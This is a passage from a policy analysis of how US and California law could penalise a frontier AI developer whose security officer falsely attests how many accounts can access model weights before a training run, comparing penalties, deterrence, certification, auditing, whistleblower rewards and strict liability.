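| Readers of a public web page | FTC | None | No | No fine for a first violation; up to $53,088 for each later violation of an order | Possibly, if the FTC names the CISO in its order |
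| Investors in a private share sale | SEC, the investors, federal prosecutors | Knowledge or recklessness; negligence for some SEC charges; intent to defraud for a prosecution | Only in the investors' own suits | Investors' losses, with no fixed cap; 20 years in prison for wire fraud | Yes |
| Buyers in a public offering, if the sentence is in the registration statement | The buyers, under section 11 | None for the company | Yes | The buyers' losses, measured from the offering price | Not usually under section 11, since a CISO rarely signs the registration statement |
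| A government buyer | Justice Department or a whistleblower, under the False Claims Act; federal prosecutors | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness; intent to defraud for a prosecution | No, but the damages depend on it | Three times the loss, plus up to $28,619 per false claim; 20 years in prison for wire fraud | Yes |
| A federal reviewer | Federal prosecutors, under section 1001 | Knowing and wilful | No | Five years in prison, plus a fine | Yes |
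| California, through the developer's published framework | State Attorney General, under SB 53 | None, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | No | $1 million per violation | No |

The FTC and investors could both bring claims against a publicly traded developer over the same web page, because investors can read the page too, as they could SolarWinds' Security Statement.

The FTC could still bring such a case under its current priorities. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency has cut back on cases over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. A developer might object on free speech grounds. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes the FTC's proposed policy on the accuracy of AI models, notes that the agency has long policed commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a transaction. An attestation on a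 sales page fits that description, but one in an essay about AI policy may not.

The row for a federal reviewer is partly hypothetical, because no federal official currently decides whether a training run may begin. A developer could still send its statement to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. Prosecutors would have to show that a lie about access could have influenced a decision that CAISI or another agency had to make. They might be able to show this if an agency was considering whether to use the model, but it would be much easier if CAISI had the power to delay the run.

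Of the recipients in the table, only California could penalize the developer for breaking its level 4 promise without proving that the developer lied, and only if the developer had put that promise in its framework.

The results would change if nobody had shown the CISO the review. A charge under section 1001 would probably fail. An investor fraud suit would depend on whether the CISO was reckless or another senior officer knew. The FTC and buyers in a public offering could proceed much as before. In California, and in a case over a government contract, the outcome would depend heavily on how carefully the CISO had checked.

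### Does the penalty exceed the saving?

Suppose that limiting access, adding approvals and delaying the run while engineers do the work would cost $50 million. A developer that cares only about money will lie if it expects the lie to cost less than that. If C is the saving, F is the penalty and p is the chance of having to pay it, the penalty deters the lie only if p × F is at least C.

If p is 0.2, F has to be at least $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million. The chance of paying, p, is the chance that an investigator both finds the lie and wins the case. A 50% chance of finding the lie and a 40% chance of then winning give a p of 0.2.

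The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $200,000. The developer would profit from the violation even if California were certain to catch it.

| What the developer might have to pay | Amount | Expected cost if p is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| 240 SB 53 violations, one for each account above 60 | $240 million | $48 million |
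| Triple damages on a government loss of $20 million | $60 million | $12 million |
| Triple damages on a government loss of $90 million | $270 million | $54 million |
| Section 11 damages of 30 cents a share on 980 million shares | $294 million | $58.8 million |

Counting every extra account as a violation nearly works, but a court is unlikely to accept that count because the CISO made one statement. The developer could violate the law again by repeating the statement, but it would have to do so 250 times, or 84 times with New York's higher penalty for later violations.

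Triple damages deter only when the government's loss is large, and if the software worked there may be almost none.

Investor losses can easily exceed $250 million at a company the size of Anthropic, whose offering is the source of the share count in the table. But a company owes nothing under section 11 for a false statement that never comes to light, because the statement never moves the share price.

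Under federal criminal law, a judge can also fine a convicted company up to twice what it gained from the crime. If the whole $50 million counted as gain, the fine could reach $100 million. A fine of twice the gain deters a company only if its chance of having to pay is at least one half.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, suggests penalties on a more useful scale. In its hypothetical federal system, fines for critical violations, such as systemic security failures, start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem, reaching $250 million after 48 days. The report also suggests capping total fines at a fixed percentage of annual revenue, such as 2%. With a 2% cap, only a developer with annual revenue of at least $12.5 billion could owe $250 million. The maximum fine would be much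 smaller for start-ups with valuable weights but few customers.

Raising the chance of paying (p) can work as well as raising the penalty (F). If an insider's report increased p from 0.2 to 0.8, the necessary penalty would fall from $250 million to $62.5 million.

Personal prosecution changes the calculation because the CISO doesn't receive the $50 million. A CISO who would gain only a bonus, or just keep their job, may refuse to sign even if the chance of conviction is only 5%, since they would have to serve any sentence themselves even if the company paid their legal bills. The effect is hard to estimate because Joseph Sullivan received probation, and a determined company could look for a more willing signer or withhold the review from its current one.

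The formula leaves out lost customers, damaged reputations and executives who would refuse to lie however much they stood to gain. It is a reasonable test of whether a penalty would deter a developer that these other pressures don't deter.

### Why model weights are a hard case

When thieves steal payment cards, customers eventually notice strange charges. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to use its copy quietly. The victims of the false statement may therefore never complain, which keeps p low. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic proposes that developers report any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody is hurt. That would improve on SB 53's narrow rule, but developers can report only the thefts they discover.

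The penalty also comes too late. If a spy copies the weights in June and a court fines the developer two years later, the fine doesn't retrieve the copy. It can protect those weights only if the threat of it makes the developer honest before April. The developer may also be unable to pay for the harm if someone uses the stolen model in a major attack.

Some proposed checks would also come too late. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require a government evaluation before a developer releases a model, but by then the weights would already have spent months on the developer's machines. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the evaluator could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

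Higher penalties can also backfire by making attestations vaguer. A lawyer who sees a possible fine of $250 million will advise the CISO to replace "60 named people" with "appropriate access controls". The developer then avoids most of the legal risk without changing any accounts. A large penalty for false answers is useful only if the developer must answer a precise question.

### Prescribed wording

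A regulator could supply the wording and leave only the numbers blank: "At noon on 1 March, ___ accounts could read the storage system that will hold the weights. ___ of them could do so without a second person's approval." The hypothetical developer would have to write 300 in both spaces or tell a lie that an investigator could easily prove.

Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar criticism of the disclosure rules in OpenAI's blueprint. A developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact, using categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She wants the law to specify the reports' required fields, level of detail and frequency, with someone to settle disputes over redactions. She also argues that the definitions of terms such as "severe risk" will determine whether anything in the blueprint is enforceable.

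The usual objection to fixed rules is that they become outdated. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under such rules may complete the checklist and assume they are secure, although another interviewee, a security manager, found clear requirements easier to follow.

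These objections apply more strongly to rules about how to protect weights than to questions about who can open them. A question about access could still become outdated, for instance if AI agents did most of the work and a question about "named people" no longer covered the accounts that mattered. The regulator should be able to revise the form without waiting for a new statute.

### A dated signature from a named officer

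Of the developers' proposals, Anthropic's framework comes closest to a signed attestation. Developers would certify each year that they had complied with their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Each safety framework would have to name the officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. Anthropic also proposes that penalties for failing to evaluate models, publish a framework or report incidents grow with a developer's global revenue. If lawmakers applied the same scale to false certificates, it would help keep those penalties from being small relative to a large developer's revenue.

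Anthropic would have to follow these rules, so its support is some evidence that a large developer could accept them. The details are weaker than the outline. The certificate is annual, so it could be eleven months old when a training run begins, and Anthropic does not say that the accountable officer must sign it. It would confirm compliance with a document that describes security only "at a general level", so an officer could truthfully certify that the company had maintained a security programme while 300 accounts remained open.

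A better rule would require an officer to make a reasonable inquiry and sign again shortly before each large run. Without the duty to inquire, an officer who has seen nothing would be safer than one who has read the review. The staff who control access could give the officer signed supporting statements, like the subcertifications at SolarWinds. This would add work, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each starts few runs above 10^26 operations.

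### Correcting the statement and keeping the evidence

Security changes constantly, so even an honest attestation can soon become wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The same rule would suit an attestation. If the number of accounts rose above 60, the developer would have to send a correction. On the morning the run began, it would also have to confirm or replace the old figure.

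Under a duty to correct, MORSECORP would have broken a separate rule by leaving a false score in a government database for eleven months. But the duty would still leave a loophole. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer can drop a safety commitment just by publishing an updated policy. Similarly, the invented developer could correct "60" to "300" on 31 March and start training the next day. A correction protects the weights only if its recipient can insist on changes.

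The developer should also have to keep a copy of the access list, the approval settings and the review as they stood on 1 March. Otherwise an investigator who arrives in November will find a system that engineers have changed many times. Khan would have developers file an unredacted version of their reports with a regulator, so that someone outside the company can check whether the reports are complete. Anthropic would instead give the government detailed security documentation on request.

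A regulator that held every developer's full security records would be an attractive target for the spies the rules are meant to stop. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the records themselves and sending the regulator only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later changes to the records. But the fingerprint could not show that the records were accurate to begin with.

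### What an outside assessor can find

Companies that assess their own compliance have a poor record. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. When the health department began auditing a sample of the organizations that had been judging their own compliance with its privacy rules, it found widespread violations. The Defence Department had relied on contractors to attest to their own security, and its audits in 2019 found some without multi-factor authentication.

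These cases show only that unchecked attestations are often wrong, not that the signers lied. Some organizations probably misunderstood the rules. Mitch and colleagues also admit that they could not determine which kind of regime produces the best security, because public data on security performance is limited.

Outside assessment can fail too. In the payment card industry, some of the tools used to scan merchants' systems missed known weaknesses, so merchants received certificates they did not deserve. Assessors of AI developers face a harder problem, because a developer might deceive them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. In the near term, they want the leading developers to reach the second level, where auditors get more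 inside information but still rely partly on what the company tells them.

That is less discouraging for a narrow attestation than for an audit of the whole company. An assessor could ask for a live list of accounts and try to open a test file without a second approval. A developer might conceal another copy of the storage system, but it would need help from several people, any of whom could report it.

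*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 would also require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft, which also proposed whistleblower protections, possible civil penalties and the pre-emption of some state laws, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey et al.). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

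Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before federal evaluators and auditors are ready, there may be a period when neither system works.

### Paying the people who know

The engineers who wrote the February review know that the statement is false, and an investigator may not find out for years unless one of them speaks up. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but not contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that covering contractors and other outsiders may improve accountability, but developers may have to set up more reporting channels and legal procedures.

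Anthropic's proposal would cover contractors but would not pay anyone. A reward like those in the False Claims Act settlements would be a stronger incentive, if the penalty were large enough. A 20 percent share of $62.5 million is $12.5 million, but the same share of SB 53's $1 million maximum is $200,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career.

Rewards may tempt an employee to delay reporting a problem while it gets worse, since a larger penalty means a larger reward. When model weights are at risk, a report that comes a few weeks late could be too late to protect them. A lawmaker could discourage waiting by offering larger rewards for reports made before a training run begins.

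### Protection for a developer that admits the gap

An officer who would lose the training run by writing "300" has a strong reason to write "60". Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers time to correct failures before penalties apply, for example 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. In the invented example, a 30-day period starting on 1 March ends on 31 March, just before training begins. A 90-day period ends on 30 May, when the vulnerable weights would have existed for almost two months. Any grace period for a pre-training attestation should therefore end when the run starts.

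Policy groups disagree about how much protection a cooperative developer deserves. Ball (2025) proposes that developers who opt in to certification by government-approved private bodies receive protection from tort suits (private claims for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. Anthropic opposes any such immunity under a federal system. Brundage and colleagues want "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing, but not a gap in liability.

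For attestations, the narrowest protection for honest answers seems best. A developer that truthfully reports 300 accounts should not be penalized for the admission, and a regulator might give it time to close them. The developer should still be liable if it trains anyway and the exposed weights help someone commit an attack. Otherwise, developers could avoid liability for bad security just by admitting to it.

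### Liability for harm instead of statements

Some scholars would put less weight on what developers say. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its systems cause even if no one can prove its safety plan was inadequate. The commentary favors this approach because it wants developers to ask how to make their systems safe, rather than which boxes to check to keep the Attorney General from winning a case. An article in Lawfare similarly argues for tort suits as an incentive while federal regulation remains uncertain.

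Under this approach, developers could not avoid liability by using vague language. A developer that promised only "appropriate access controls" would owe as much as one that lied about 60 people. The approach would also help people injured in an attack, who could not sue over the attestation.

But it suits stolen weights less well than ordinary accidents. Victims would need to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the attacker used a stolen copy, or at least that the developer was responsible for what the copy did. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would treat frontier models as products and make the adequacy of a developer's "safety and security protocols" relevant to whether a model was defective. The draft does not treat the developer as the manufacturer if a third party has "substantially altered the model". A thief who retrained stolen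 weights to remove their safeguards might fit that exception, unless lawmakers rewrote it.

Strict liability also provides no remedy for a theft that has not yet injured anyone. A foreign government could study the copied weights for years without injuring anyone who could sue, but a regulator could still prove that the CISO's statement was false by counting the accounts and testing the approvals. The two kinds of liability are compatible, and together they would give a developer a reason to secure the weights and to describe that security honestly.
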